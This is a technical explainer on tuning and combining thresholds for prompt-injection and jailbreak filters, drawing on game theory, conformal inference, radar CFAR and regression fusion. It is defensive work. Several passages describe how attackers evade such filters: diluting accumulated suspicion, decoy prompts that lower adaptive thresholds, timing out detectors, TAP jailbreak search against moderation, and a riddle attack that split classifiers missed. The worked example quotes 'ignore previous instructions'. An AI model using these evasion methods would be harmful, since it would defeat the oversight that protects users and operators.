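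On its own, the bot rule would let through even the most blatant injection, with a score of 1, if a person typed it or a script passed for a person. It works well on top of a general rule. Blocking all requests that score below 20, and those from likely bots that score below 30, gives a contextual threshold that meets the precaution above, because an attacker who hides the automation still faces the cut-off of 20.

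Cloudflare says that the threshold is the setting that varies between customers. However, it publishes no false-positive or detection rates for the score bands and describes them only as more or less likely to contain an injection, so a customer can't work out from them how a cut-off of 30 would affect its own traffic. If Cloudflare updated the detector behind the scores, the error rates at that cut-off could change, and the customer would need to measure them again.

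### Attackers who know the thresholds

An attacker who learns which contexts have lenient thresholds will target those contexts. Game theorists start from this assumption in a Stackelberg game, where one side commits to a strategy and the other sees it and picks the best reply.

*Optimal Personalized Filtering Against Spear-Phishing Attacks* (Laszka, Vorobeychik and Koutsoukos, 2015) uses such a game to set a separate email threshold for each employee in an organisation. Each threshold gives that employee a miss rate f. The attacker can write to only a few people without attracting attention, and chooses those with the highest f × L, where L is the expected damage if malicious mail reaches that person.

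Suppose the attacker can write to only one person, either a payroll clerk with L = 10 or an intern with L = 1. If the filter misses 20% of attacks on everyone, the attacker writes to the clerk and expects to do 2 units of damage. The organisation could lower the clerk's threshold until the filter misses only 5%, and raise the intern's until it misses 50%. The attacker then expects to do 0.5 units of damage by writing to either. The filter also blocks more of the clerk's harmless mail than before, and less of the intern's.

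Laszka and colleagues proved that the best thresholds follow this levelling pattern, with f × L equal for many employees. An employee's f × L stays above the common level only if a stricter threshold would block too much harmless mail. It stays below that level if the threshold that suits ordinary malicious mail already makes the employee a poor target.

They tested the idea on two public email collections, with 31 simulated employees and damage values from 0.5 to 5.5. On both collections, personal thresholds gave a lower expected loss than either of two uniform thresholds, and the advantage didn't shrink as the attacker targeted more people. These results depend heavily on the model. The simulated attacker behaved exactly as the theory assumes, and the damage values were invented. The error rates came from general email collections, and carefully targeted mail is probably harder to detect.

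Later work relaxed some of the assumptions. *Optimizing Personalized Email Filtering Thresholds to Mitigate Sequential Spear Phishing Attacks* (Zhao, An and Kiekintveld, 2016) models an attacker who plans a series of attacks, and personal thresholds still beat two existing methods. *Multi-Defender Strategic Filtering Against Spear-Phishing Attacks* (Laszka, Lou and Vorobeychik, 2016) models users who each choose a threshold in their own interest. When all users and the attacker choose at the same time, the model always has one stable outcome, which is also the best for the users as a group.

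The potential damage can also change over time. *Optimal Thresholds for Anomaly-Based Intrusion Detection in Dynamical Environments* (Ghafouri, Abbas and colleagues, 2016) simulates a water network in which an attack on the pressure sensors does more damage when demand is high. A lower threshold detects an attack sooner but raises more false alarms, and the attacker knows the whole day's schedule of thresholds before choosing when to start. The paper compares the best fixed threshold with the best schedule, counting each false alarm as a loss of 8 units and each change of threshold as a loss of 10.

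| | Fixed threshold | Scheduled thresholds |
|---|---|---|
| Detection delay | 6 hours all day | 23 hours until late morning, then 1 to 3 hours |
| Damage from the worst attack | 99 | 39 |
| False alarms and threshold changes | 83 | 100 |
| Total loss | 182 | 139 |

The schedule cut the total loss by 24% even though the attacker knew the schedule. When each change cost 45 units or more, the best schedule kept the threshold fixed.

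The water network's detector keeps measuring, so it can catch an attack that began in a lenient hour once the strict hours begin and the threshold drops. A prompt filter, however, usually scores a text only once, on arrival. If it passes an injection at a lenient threshold and the agent later gains a payment tool, the filter won't score the text again. An application that varies its threshold with tool access should therefore rescore everything the model can still read whenever it adds a more dangerous tool.

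### Suspicion that builds up in a session

The detector in the water example also shows how a session-dependent threshold can work. It uses a cumulative sum, or CUSUM, which carries suspicion over from one step to the next:

S(k) = max(0, S(k − 1) + z(k)).

Here z(k) is the evidence from step k, on a scale where normal behaviour averages below zero. The detector raises an alarm when S gets high enough.

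For a chat, z could be the message's score minus 0.2, and the filter could intervene when S reaches 0.7. The first message then needs a score of 0.90 to trigger the filter. If it scores 0.45, S rises to 0.25, and the second message needs only 0.65. If the second scores 0.50, S rises to 0.55, and the threshold for the third falls to 0.35. A third message with a score of 0.40 then triggers the filter, although no message scored above 0.50.

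Attackers can dilute this signal with harmless messages. A message that scores 0.02 takes 0.18 off the sum, so two of them would have cancelled out what the first suspicious message added. Attackers can also reset the sum by starting a new session, unless the operator tracks suspicion by account.

Long sessions also create more chances for false alarms. With a fixed threshold and an FPR of 1% per message, a benign session of 50 messages has about a 39% chance of at least one false alarm if the messages are independent. Accumulated suspicion makes this chance harder to calculate, because one odd message affects the threshold for the next. An operator should therefore set the limit on S from a sample of whole benign sessions, counting each session once.

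### Updating the level after each benign text

A feedback-driven threshold is meant for traffic that changes in ways nobody wrote down in advance. Gibbs and Candès (2021), in *Adaptive Conformal Inference Under Distribution Shift*, proposed the best-known rule of this kind. They designed it for prediction intervals, but it carries over to a filter that intervenes when a text's conformal p-value is at or below α. The filter replaces the fixed α with a level α(t) and updates it after each benign text:

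α(t+1) = α(t) + γ(α − err(t)).

In this version, err(t) is 1 if the filter flagged the t-th benign text and 0 if it let the text through. The constant γ sets the step size. After a false alarm the level falls, which raises the threshold on the score, and after each correct pass the level rises slightly.

Gibbs and Candès used γ = 0.005 in their tests. With that value, a target of 1% and a starting level of 1%, five benign texts might change the level as follows:

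| Benign text | Level | Filter's decision | Next level |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.000% | Pass | 1.005% |
| 2 | 1.005% | Pass | 1.010% |
| 3 | 1.010% | False alarm | 0.515% |
| 4 | 0.515% | Pass | 0.520% |
| 5 | 0.520% | False alarm | 0.025% |

At a 1% target, it takes 99 correct passes to make up for one false alarm. The last level in the table is below the smallest possible p-value, which is 0.1% with 999 calibration texts, so the filter can't flag anything, however blatant, until another 15 benign texts have passed. A smaller γ avoids such jumps but reacts more slowly when traffic really does change. Gibbs and Candès found that the best step size grows with the square root of the rate of change, but an operator doesn't know that rate. *Conformal Inference for Online Prediction with Arbitrary Distribution Shifts* (2022) later gave a version whose short-term guarantee no longer requires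 knowing the rate.

The long-run guarantee needs no assumptions about the traffic at all. Adding up the updates over T benign texts gives

number of false alarms = αT + (α(1) − α(T+1))/γ.

The level can't fall below −γ, because at a negative level the filter flags nothing and the level starts to rise again. The number of false alarms therefore exceeds αT by at most (α(1) + γ)/γ, which is 3 in the example, no matter how long the filter runs. The limit on how far it can fall short of αT is much looser. Gibbs and Candès's general bound on the gap between the realised rate and the target, in either direction, is 199/T here, so it takes 19,900 benign texts to guarantee a rate within one percentage point of the target.

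The guarantee is this strong only because the rule turns the filter off when false alarms accumulate, regardless of how many attacks get through while it is off.

Gibbs and Candès tested the rule on predictions of stock-market volatility, with intervals meant to contain the true value 90% of the time. The rule kept the actual rate close to 90% throughout, while intervals with a fixed level failed badly for some stocks, including the mortgage company Fannie Mae during the 2008 financial crisis. Each trading day showed whether the previous prediction had been right, but a prompt filter gets this feedback only if somebody labels the text.

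### Labels that come only from alarms

Most filters get their labels from the texts they flag: users complain when the filter refuses an ordinary request, and reviewers check the alarms. Attacks that get through unnoticed receive no label. If the operator updates the threshold using only labels from flagged texts, every false alarm makes the filter less strict and nothing makes it stricter again.

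The same thing happens when people adjust thresholds by hand. Suppose the bell-curve detector from earlier sections screens 1,000,000 prompts a day, including 100 attacks, and its operator raises the threshold twice to reduce false alarms.

| FPR | False alarms | Attacks caught | Share of alarms that are real | Attacks missed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 9,999 | 75 | 0.7% | 25 |
| 0.1% | 1,000 | 46 | 4.4% | 54 |
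| 0.01% | 100 | 24 | 19% | 76 |

After each change, a review of the alarms shows fewer false alarms and a higher share of real ones. The review doesn't include the figure in the last column, which has tripled. The stricter settings may still be right for a service where false alarms do a lot of harm, but the operator can't tell from the alarms alone.

Cloudflare's tuning advice has a mild form of this problem. It tells customers to log prompts that score below 40, lower the cut-off if the log contains legitimate prompts, and raise it if attacks are getting through. An attack that scores 60 never enters that log. A customer who blocks below 25 and logs below 40 would see only the missed attacks that score from 25 to 39. To find the rest, the customer would have to log and inspect some prompts from across the whole scale.

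### Reviewing some of the texts that pass

Labelling a random share of the passed texts corrects the bias. In *Taming False Positives in Out-of-Distribution Detection with Human Feedback*, Vishwakarma, Lin and Vinayak (2024) used this idea to update the threshold for detecting images that don't belong to any category a classifier knows. They define a false positive as an unfamiliar image that the system accepts, which for a filter would be a missed attack.

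A person labels every flagged input and a random fraction q of the passed ones. Each missed outlier found in the random sample counts as 1/q outliers, which makes the estimated miss rate correct on average. The system adds a margin for sampling error and picks the most lenient threshold at which the estimate plus the margin stays within the target miss rate. At first the margin is so wide that no threshold qualifies, so the person labels everything.

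They measured how long this initial period lasted on artificial scores, with a target miss rate of 5% and q = 0.2.

| Outliers among inputs | Inputs before the first usable threshold | Outliers among them |
|---|---|---|
| 20% | 1,770 | 354 |
| 10% | 3,549 | 355 |
| 5% | 7,054 | 353 |
| 2.5% | 14,167 | 354 |

The last column, calculated from the other two, shows that the method needed about 354 labelled outliers in every case. If the pattern holds at lower outlier rates, a service where 1 prompt in 10,000 is an attack would have to label about 3.5 million prompts before it could relax its threshold at all. At a million prompts a day, reviewers would have to read every prompt for three and a half days, and then at least 200,000 a day to maintain the random sample.

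Smaller samples are more practical to review but turn up few missed attacks. In the example with an FPR of 1%, 25 attacks a day get through. With a 1% sample of the passed prompts, reviewers would read about 9,900 prompts a day and find one missed attack every four days on average, and each one they found would count as 100 in the estimate.

The method's guarantee covers only traffic that doesn't change. For changing traffic, Vishwakarma and colleagues estimate the miss rate from a sliding window of the most recent labelled outliers. A shorter window reveals a change sooner, but its margin of error stays too wide to reach the best threshold. When they emptied the window after detecting a change, a window of 10,000 was a better compromise than 5,000. In the experiments they also replaced the margin from their proof with a narrower one tuned by simulation, because the original was too cautious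 to be practical.

*ASAT* (Yamada, Vishwakarma and Vinayak, 2025) extends the method so that the labels also improve the scores. Its guarantee again requires stable traffic. The system must also estimate the miss rate only from labels collected since the scoring last changed, so each retraining restarts the count. When the outliers changed, the miss rate exceeded the target until the system adapted. Both papers report tests on images, and neither covers outliers designed to get past the system.

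### Radar's constant false-alarm rate

Radar engineers have been adjusting thresholds to a changing background since the 1960s. A radar has to pick out an aircraft or ship from clutter, the echoes of waves and terrain, whose strength varies from place to place. Weinberg (2017), in *An Introduction to Radar Sliding Window Detectors*, describes the classic method. It compares the echo from one cell, a small range of distances, with the sum of the echoes from N neighbouring cells, and reports a target if the echo is more than τ times that sum. When clutter follows an exponential distribution, the false-alarm rate is

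P = (1 + τ)^(−N).

The formula doesn't depend on the strength of the clutter. If the sea gets rougher, the threshold rises with it and the false-alarm rate stays the same, so engineers call this a constant false-alarm rate (CFAR) detector. With 32 neighbouring cells and a false-alarm rate of 1 in 10,000, τ is 0.334, which puts the threshold at 10.7 times the average neighbouring echo. If the true clutter level were known, 9.2 times that level would be enough, but the multiplier has to be higher because the level is estimated from the neighbouring cells.

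The method fails when a second target lies among the neighbouring cells, because the detector counts its echo as background. By Weinberg's formula, the detector finds an aircraft 90% of the time if the aircraft's average echo is about 100 times as strong as the clutter. The detection rate falls to 65% if one of the 32 neighbouring cells contains a steady echo 100 times as strong as the clutter, and to 3% if that steady echo is 1,000 times as strong.

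The usual remedy is to replace the sum with a single ranked value, such as the second-highest neighbouring echo, so that one strong echo can't raise the threshold. Rohling proposed this in *Radar CFAR thresholding in clutter and multiple target situations* (1983). Weinberg's simulations confirm that it detects targets better than the sum does when there is strong interference, and slightly worse when there is none. More recently, *CT-CFAR A Robust CFAR Detector Based on CLEAN and Truncated Statistics* (2025) presents a method meant to separate target echoes from noise before estimating the background, but the method performs less well when targets are very close together.

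A prompt filter that sets its threshold at the 99th percentile of the last 10,000 inputs is a ranked-value detector of this kind. A few attacks in the window have little effect, but enough of them raise the threshold, as they do in a calibration set drawn from live traffic. In radar, a second aircraft enters the window by accident, whereas an attacker can deliberately send 200 crude injections in the morning so that the filter passes a careful one in the afternoon.

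### Limits on movement

This objection applies to learning from traffic in general, because anyone who shapes the traffic can shape the threshold, even when every label is correct. With Gibbs and Candès's rule and a 1% target, an attacker could send harmless prompts that look like injections, such as questions about whether to ignore a compiler warning. Reviewers would rightly mark them as false alarms. If such prompts make up 1% of the labelled benign texts, they account for all the false alarms the target allows, and the level keeps falling until the filter stops flagging them. Real injections with similar scores then pass too. On a service with 5,000 prompts a day, the attacker would need only about 50 of these decoys a day.

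A flood of bland prompts raises the level instead, so the filter refuses more ordinary requests.

An operator can limit the damage by keeping the level within fixed bounds, for example between 0.2% and 2%. The bell-curve detector's detection rate is 55% at a level of 0.2%, 75% at 1% and 83% at 2%. From a level of 1%, the decoys could then lower the detection rate by 20 percentage points but couldn't turn the filter off, and a flood of bland prompts could at most double the nominal false-alarm rate.

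The bounds remove the long-run guarantee. *When World Models Lie* (2026), which applies the same rule to safety in robotics, states the guarantee only for updates that leave α(t) unclipped. For example, if an application starts handling a new kind of document and 5% of its benign texts have p-values below 0.2%, a filter held at the lower bound will keep refusing 5% of them. An unbounded rule would have brought the rate back to 1% by raising the threshold further, but would also have missed more attacks. Since the rule can't distinguish a new kind of document from a batch of decoys, reaching a bound should trigger a human review and, if the new texts are genuine, a fresh calibration.

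Limiting how fast the level can change also helps. If it can move by at most 0.1 percentage points a day, decoys need at least eight days to push it from 1% to the lower bound, which gives reviewers time to notice that the same few accounts cause most of the false alarms. Counting at most one label per account per day raises the number of accounts an attacker needs. The operator can also freeze updates when an alarm for a new source of attacks goes off.

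## Combining several signals: fixed rules and regression

A threshold applies to a single number, but an operator who runs a keyword list, a classifier and a probe on the same text gets three, which often conflict. Rule arbitration resolves conflicts with a fixed rule, such as blocking the text if any detector flags it. Score fusion combines the signals into one score with its own threshold.

### Votes, priorities and vetoes

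An any-fires rule blocks a text if at least one detector flags it, a majority rule if more than half do, and an all-fire rule only if every detector does. Suppose m detectors each have an FPR of f and raise their false alarms independently. The FPR of the any-fires rule is then

1 − (1 − f)^m.

If any one detector can flag a text, five detectors that each flag 1% of benign texts will together flag 4.9%, assuming their false alarms are independent. Limiting each detector to 0.2% keeps the overall false positive rate (FPR) at or below 1% even if the false alarms are related, because the overall FPR can't exceed the sum of the five. With independent false alarms and all five detectors at 1%, a majority rule would flag about 1 benign text in 100,000, and a rule requiring all five to fire would flag 1 in 10 billion.

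The stricter rules flag so little here only because the detectors' thresholds stayed the same. A fair comparison resets the thresholds so that every rule has an overall FPR of 1%. The next table does this for five invented detectors whose benign scores are independent and follow a bell curve with a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1. In one case, an attack raises all five scores by 1.5. In the other, it raises only one score by 4, with each detector equally likely to be affected.

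| Rule | FPR of each detector | Detection when all five react | Detection when one reacts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Any fires | 0.2% | 36% | 87% |
| Majority | 10.6% | 68% | 6% |
| All fire | 39.8% | 57% | 3% |
| Threshold on the sum of the scores | – | 85% | 30% |

When an attack raises every detector's score slightly, the any-fires rule discards most of the evidence, because five scores just below their thresholds don't trigger it. When each detector catches a different kind of attack, any-fires is by far the best of the four rules. An operator who picks one of these rules is therefore guessing how attacks will affect the detectors.

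A priority rule checks the detectors' results in a fixed order and uses the first conclusive one. A veto lets one signal cancel a block, for example when the text comes from an approved source. Vetoes reduce false alarms, but an attacker who can trigger one can get any text past the filter. The keyword rules that Akinrele and Gowda tested include a mild veto, which takes 1.2 points off the score of a prompt that mentions homework, research or defence. Anyone can add such words to an attack, so the deduction applies only if no other rule has found signs of an override, evasion or harm. It did not apply to a prompt that told the model it was a cybersecurity researcher and asked it to play a malicious actor and describe the steps of a phishing attack by text message.

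### What "any fires" costs

In *Jailbreaking Attacks vs. Content Safety Filters*, Xin, Chen and colleagues (2026) ran ten jailbreak methods against six filters, using 417 harmful requests. They found that nearly every method could be detected by at least one filter, which makes any-fires look attractive. They also ran the filters on requests without jailbreaks, half of them harmful and half harmless but on the same topics.

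| Filter | Detection rate | FPR |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's moderation service | 77% | 5% |
| Llama Guard | 96% | 6% |
| Prompt Guard | 100% | 100% |
| InjecGuard | 47% | 6% |
| GradSafe | 97% | 12% |
| o3, a general-purpose OpenAI model | 99% | 14% |

Prompt Guard flagged every harmless request, so its near-perfect detection of jailbreaks doesn't show that it can tell the two apart. A rule that blocks a request when any filter flags it would therefore block every harmless request if it included Prompt Guard. The other five filters would together flag at least 14% of the harmless requests, which is o3's rate alone, and at most 43%, which is the sum of all five rates. If their false alarms were independent, they would flag 36%. A chart in the same paper implies lower rates for some filters, such as 2% for GradSafe. Ordinary traffic would also cause fewer false alarms, because these harmless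 requests closely resembled harmful ones. One asked for a tutorial on how bomb technology has evolved.

Most of the useful detection came from o3, which missed at most 9% of attempts for every pairing of jailbreak method and guarded model. Adding the other filters could therefore catch few additional attempts but cause many more false alarms. These figures count an attempt as caught if the filter flagged either the prompt or the model's response. An input filter sees only the prompt, and o3 flagged just 23% of the AutoDAN prompts written for Mistral.

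### Points and weighted sums

Older security tools dealt with conflicting signals by adding up points. SpamAssassin, an open-source spam filter, gives each matching rule points and by default marks a message as spam when the total reaches 5. The Core Rule Set for ModSecurity, a firewall for web applications, does the same for web requests and calls the total an anomaly score.

A sum lets weak signals add up, which any-fires does not, but how well it works depends on the points assigned to each signal. The Core Rule Set assigns points by severity. By default, a match with a critical rule is worth 5 points, which is also the blocking threshold, so any critical rule can block a request alone, as it would under any-fires. Severity describes how much damage an attack would do, but the points should also reflect how strongly a match suggests an attack, because a rule for a very damaging attack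 can match many harmless requests.

SpamAssassin's developers have long used mail sorted into spam and non-spam to tune the points each rule adds. Scano and colleagues did something similar for ModSecurity in *ModSec-Learn* (2024). They kept the Core Rule Set's rules but trained a model on labelled requests to set the weight of each match, and reported a better trade-off between detection and false alarms than with the severity points.

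### Why the likelihood ratio is the best combination

Let x stand for all the signals from one text, such as a classifier score of 0.95, no keyword match and a web page as the source. The likelihood ratio compares how common that combination is among attacks and among benign texts:

LR(x) = P(x | attack) / P(x | benign).

A filter that blocks every text whose likelihood ratio is at or above some cutoff c catches at least as large a share of attacks as any other filter that uses the same signals and has an FPR no higher. The proof starts by setting aside the texts that both filters block.

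- In the region that only the likelihood-ratio filter blocks, the share of all attacks is at least c times the share of all benign texts.
- In the region that only the rival blocks, the share of all attacks is at most c times the share of all benign texts.
- The rival's region holds no larger a share of benign texts, because its overall FPR is no higher.

The rival therefore can't detect a larger share of attacks, a result known as the Neyman–Pearson lemma. An operator who wants to minimise expected cost can use the same ratio, because the odds that a text is an attack equal LR(x) times the odds implied by the prevalence.

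The lemma explains the results in the table of invented detectors. When an attack raises all five scores equally, the likelihood ratio rises with their sum, so no rule can beat a threshold on the sum, which catches 85% at an FPR of 1%. When an attack raises only one score by 4, the likelihood ratio is the average of e^(4s − 8) over the five scores s. The highest score dominates that average, so the any-fires rule does well.

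The lemma covers only the signals that reach the final step. If two detectors each read half of an exchange, their scores may miss evidence that is visible only in the whole. *Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei and colleagues, 2026) describes an example from Anthropic's safeguards, where one classifier read the prompt and another read only the response. Attackers had the model answer in riddles, with harmless names standing in for chemicals, so the response looked innocent without the prompt. A single classifier that read both allowed 2 serious breaches in 226,000 attack queries, compared with 13 in 695,000 for the pair. That is about half the breach rate, but chance could explain the difference because the single classifier had only two breaches.

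### When logistic regression reproduces it

Operators don't know the likelihood ratio and have to estimate it. Logistic regression does this by adding up weighted signals and converting the total into a probability:

p = 1 / (1 + e^(−z)), where z = w₀ + w₁x₁ + … + wₘxₘ.

The total z is the log-odds that the text is an attack, so it should equal the log-odds of the prevalence plus ln LR(x). Logistic regression can therefore match the best combination exactly when ln LR(x) is a weighted sum of the inputs plus a constant.

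This holds, for example, when the signals are independent among attacks and also among benign texts. Their likelihood ratios then multiply, so the logarithms add. Suppose a detector that looks for instructions inside documents fires on 80% of attacks and 2% of benign texts. When it fires, it adds ln(0.80/0.02), or 3.7. When it does not fire, it adds ln(0.20/0.98), or −1.6. The regression represents this as a weight of 5.3 for firing and moves the −1.6 into the intercept w₀.

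A classifier's score should enter the combined score as log-odds, because log-likelihood ratios add on that scale. If the classifier is calibrated and independent of the other signals, its weight is 1. A lower weight can correct for overconfidence or for evidence that overlaps with another signal's.

Logistic regression does not need the signals to be independent. Suppose two keyword lists always match the same phrases, which are 4.5 times as common in attacks as in benign texts. Multiplying their ratios would count the same evidence twice and raise the odds of an attack about 20-fold. Logistic regression fits the weights for both lists together, so it can give each a weight of 0.75, for a total of 1.5, which is about the natural logarithm of 4.5.

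A plain weighted sum can't account for signals that matter only together. Base64 text and a question about overriding instructions may each be harmless alone, but a prompt with both is suspicious. The developer can add an input that switches on only when both signals are present. Akinrele and Gowda's keyword rules do this with a hand-set bonus for such pairs.

To fit the weights, the developer runs every detector on labelled texts and chooses the weights that make the labels most probable. These texts should be new to the detectors, because a classifier tends to be overconfident on texts it was trained on, and a regression fitted to those texts would give it too much weight. The operator can then set a threshold for the fused score from a separate benign sample, as with any other score. Fitting weights without labelled attacks requires other methods.

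### A worked example

In this invented example, a regression has an intercept of −7. It multiplies the classifier's log-odds by 0.8, adds 1.5 for a keyword match, and adds 2 for an instruction detected inside a retrieved document.

A student asks why "ignore previous instructions" works as an attack. The question matches the keyword list, and the classifier gives it an attack probability of 0.50. Separately, the assistant fetches a web page containing a polite request to forward the user's notes to an outside address. The page contains no listed phrase, but the classifier gives it 0.95, a log-odds of about 3.

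| | Student's question | Web page |
|---|---|---|
| Intercept | −7.0 | −7.0 |
| Classifier | 0.0 | +2.4 |
| Keyword match | +1.5 | 0.0 |
| Instruction in a retrieved document | 0.0 | +2.0 |
| Total | −5.5 | −2.6 |
| Probability of attack | 0.004 | 0.069 |
| Decision by regression, threshold 0.0099 | Pass | Block |
| Decision by keywords first | Block | Pass |

The threshold is for the chat assistant whose operator considers a missed attack as bad as 100 false alarms. A priority rule that lets the keyword list decide gets both texts wrong. An operator could fix this by adding exceptions for students and adding phrases for polite web pages, but each exception is another rule that can conflict with the rest.

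The decisions still depend on how common attacks are. If attacks became ten times as common, the intercept would rise by 2.3 and the probability for the student's question to 0.039, so the filter would block it.

### Learned weights in experiments

The most direct comparison of fixed and learned combinations comes from security logs. Canale (2026), in *Dynamic Reasoning in Next-Gen Detection and Response*, simulated the logs of a large technology company, with labelled attacks, and combined signals from detection rules and behavioural baselines in several ways. Canale measured the share of attacks found before false alarms exceeded ten a day.

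One fixed method was noisy-OR, which treats each signal's score w as an independent probability that something is wrong and computes the probability that at least one signal is right, 1 − (1 − w₁)(1 − w₂)… Two signals of 0.5 give 0.75. Weak signals also add up, so ten signals of 0.1 give 0.65. A variant reduced the scores of rules that fire often, so that a rule that fired 90 times a day, for example, kept a tenth of its score.

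| Combination | Attacks found, first set of runs | Attacks found, second set of runs |
|---|---|---|
| Sum of scores | 2% | – |
| Noisy-OR | 10% | – |
| Highest single score | 16% | – |
| Noisy-OR with frequent rules reduced | 49% | 45% |
| Likelihood ratio, assuming independence | – | 37% |
| Stacking | – | 59% |

Stacking means training a model on labelled data to combine the outputs of other detectors. Canale trained the stacking model and the likelihood ratio on three runs and tested them on seven others. The stacking model did just as well without 10 of the 26 attack types in its training data.

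The likelihood ratio's poor result doesn't contradict the lemma, because this version assumed independent signals. When several rules fire on the same event, the method counts that event several times. This probably explains the poor result, although Canale didn't test that explanation separately. Stacking didn't score best on every measure. Its average precision, which covers the whole range of thresholds, was 0.77, compared with 0.86 for noisy-OR with frequent rules reduced.

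Tuning weights can also reveal that a combination adds little. In *Stateful Guardrails for Multi-Turn LLM Systems*, Mishra, Chukkapalli and Naik (2026) score whole conversations, looking for harm that builds up over several turns. Their first method is a weighted average of three signals:

- how far the conversation has drifted from its opening topic
- how much sensitive information the model has disclosed
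- whether the model is refusing less often than before.

Mishra and colleagues tested the weighted average on 2,000 artificial conversations, each with eight user messages. The default weights of 0.35, 0.45 and 0.20 gave an AUROC of 0.523, barely better than guessing. Tuning the weights on validation data raised the test AUROC to 0.784, with weights of 0, 0.05 and 0.95. They say the search kept every weight at 0.05 or more, which conflicts with the 0. The tuned average relies almost entirely on the refusal signal, and they report that no mixture reached 0.85 unless that signal had all the weight.

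The refusal signal is doubtful. It detects refusals by keywords, and on 200 held-out turns its labels agreed with those derived from Llama Guard 3 only 11.5% of the time, no better than chance given the base rates. The disclosure signal was sometimes higher for benign conversations than for attacks, because some benign conversations were about historical figures such as Marie Curie and so named more recognisable people. An average with non-negative weights can't correct for this reversal. A regression could, by giving the signal a negative weight, but it would then be fitting a quirk of the benchmark.

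To detect attacks, Mishra and colleagues trained a small neural network on these signals and several others. On 972 conversations with human-written attacks, the network had an AUROC of 0.919. Qwen3Guard, a general safety classifier that they ran without further training, reached 0.997, which shows that one good detector can beat a learned combination of weaker ones.

### Adding rules to a strong classifier

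Akinrele and Gowda tested whether keyword rules help a classifier that already reads the whole prompt. They fine-tuned RoBERTa, a compact language model, on 694 prompts. They then froze the model and used a small logistic regression to combine its output probability with either the total from the keyword rules or the separate signals that make up that total. They repeated this on three splits of the data and tested on datasets not used in training. The table lists the detection rate at an FPR of 1%, then the AUROC.

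| Attacks and benign prompts | RoBERTa alone | With rule total | With separate rule signals |
|---|---|---|---|
| HarmBench and Alpaca | 43.6% (0.87) | 45.6% (0.87) | 45.6% (0.87) |
| Injections and NotInject | 11.1% (0.83) | 10.1% (0.74) | 27.9% (0.76) |
| Qualifire benchmark | 10.0% (0.84) | 9.9% (0.80) | 11.8% (0.81) |

The gain on HarmBench is about 8 of 384 attacks, which is smaller than the variation between splits. The 17-percentage-point gain on NotInject's lookalike prompts is more interesting, but an FPR of 1% there allows only three false alarms. RoBERTa's own detection rate on that set also had a standard deviation of 11 points across the three splits. The thresholds came from the test prompts, so the experiment doesn't show that an operator could have chosen them beforehand.

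Fusion lowered AUROC on both injection collections. A regression can give an unhelpful signal a weight of zero, but only if the signal is also unhelpful in the training data. Using RoBERTa's probability instead of its log-odds as an input may also have contributed. Scores of 0.99 and 0.9999 hardly differ as probabilities, although their log-odds differ by 4.6, so a small difference in the rule total could reverse the order of two texts that RoBERTa had clearly separated.

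Anthropic combines two signals that differ more in kind. A linear probe screens every exchange using the guarded model's activations. Suspicious exchanges go to a second stage, which combines the probe with a separate classifier that reads the text. Cunningham and colleagues report that the probe and the classifier pick up complementary information, so together they can resist attacks better than either alone. The complete system flagged 0.05% of production traffic, and the earlier version had a reported refusal rate of 0.38%.

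The two stages act like an all-fire rule, since the system refuses only if both flag the exchange. The first stage can therefore flag many exchanges without causing many refusals. In a version without probes, it sent about 10% of traffic to a second stage, which at its threshold flagged 0.1% of a public set of chatbot conversations. An attack that the first stage misses never reaches the second. Cunningham and colleagues set the first stage's threshold low enough to catch the vast majority of their recorded attacks.

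The 0.05% counts every flag, including correct ones, so it is close to an upper limit on the false-positive rate for that traffic. In more than 1,700 hours of testing, no attacker found a single method that drew fully detailed answers to all eight target questions. This result is for the whole system, so it doesn't show how much the combination of probe and classifier contributed.

### Missing signals

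A regression needs a value for every signal, but detectors time out and outside services fail. Filling in zero for a missing on/off signal treats the detector as if it had run and not fired. For the detector that fires on 80% of attacks and 2% of benign texts, this divides the odds of an attack by 4.9, while a missing result should leave them unchanged. An attacker who can make the detector time out, perhaps by sending a very long document, would benefit from that mistake. The any-fires rule has the same weakness, because a detector that didn't run can't fire.

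When some signals are missing, the developer can use a separate regression fitted for each common combination of available signals. If the signals are independent, the developer can simply leave out the missing detector's term, as long as the intercept doesn't already include the effect of that detector not firing. If the main detector is missing, escalating the text is safer.

Missing context can also increase false alarms. In Canale's simulation, removing the list that linked devices to their owners increased false alarms by 64%, while recall barely changed. Without the list, the system could no longer link a person's laptop to their account, so it raised separate alarms for each.

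### Weights that age

Learned weights reflect the attacks and detectors in the training data. If attackers stop using the listed phrases, the keyword weight will be too high and the classifier's weight may be too low. Updating the classifier can also make its weight wrong.

Attackers can also adapt deliberately. Xin and colleagues tested TAP, an automated method that rewrites a jailbreak until it works, against a model protected by OpenAI's moderation service. TAP succeeded 28.4% of the time when its search didn't account for the service and 88.3% when the search also had to find prompts that got past the service. An attacker who can see which attempts fail could use the same approach against a fused score.

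Fixed rules can also miss new types of attack. Canale wrote ten attack types after tuning the detection rules. The rules had found 85% of the earlier types but found only 22% of the new ones. A fusion method that also passed suspicion between connected accounts, devices and services fell from 97% to 30%. Reweighting the signals doesn't help when a new attack triggers none of the detectors.

Even without new attack types, a threshold on a fused score needs a safety margin. Canale set thresholds for ten false alarms a day on three simulated worlds, then applied them unchanged to seven others. The fusion methods averaged 8.7 to 11.0 false alarms a day, but each exceeded ten in two to four of the seven. The test didn't include the stacking model, so it doesn't show whether learned weights would have stayed within that limit more reliably.

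### Hard rules with regression in between

A fixed rule guarantees that the filter blocks whenever the listed condition holds. Regression does not, because one strong signal can outweigh the others in a weighted sum. Suppose an attacker gets the classifier in the worked example to assign a malicious document a log-odds of −6. The keyword match and the instruction detector together add 3.5, but the classifier lowers the sum by 4.8. The total is −8.3, so the filter passes the document with an estimated attack probability of 0.0002.

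The developer can limit how much any one signal can subtract from the total. With a floor of −1 on the classifier's log-odds, the same document gets a total of −4.3 and a probability of 0.013, above the threshold of 0.0099. The filter then blocks any text with both a keyword match and an embedded instruction, whatever the classifier's score, but a text with only the keyword match can still pass.

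An operator can also keep hard rules for cases where almost any match is an attack and use regression for everything else. Candidate rules can be checked on benign traffic. If a rule matches none of 2,995 independent benign texts, its FPR is at most 0.1% with 95% confidence.

The direct route is much riskier for a learned score than for such a rule. Canale tested both routes for a malware classifier, measuring how many attacks involving malicious programs the whole system found and how many false alarms it raised. In some runs, the harmless programs came from development tools that the classifier hadn't seen in training.

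| Harmless programs | Classifier's score fused with other signals | Classifier also raises alarms directly |
|---|---|---|
| Familiar tools, 300 new programs a day | 93% found, 40 false alarms a day | 95% found, 41 false alarms a day |
| Unfamiliar tools, 300 new programs a day | 61% found, 45 false alarms a day | 98% found, 99 false alarms a day |
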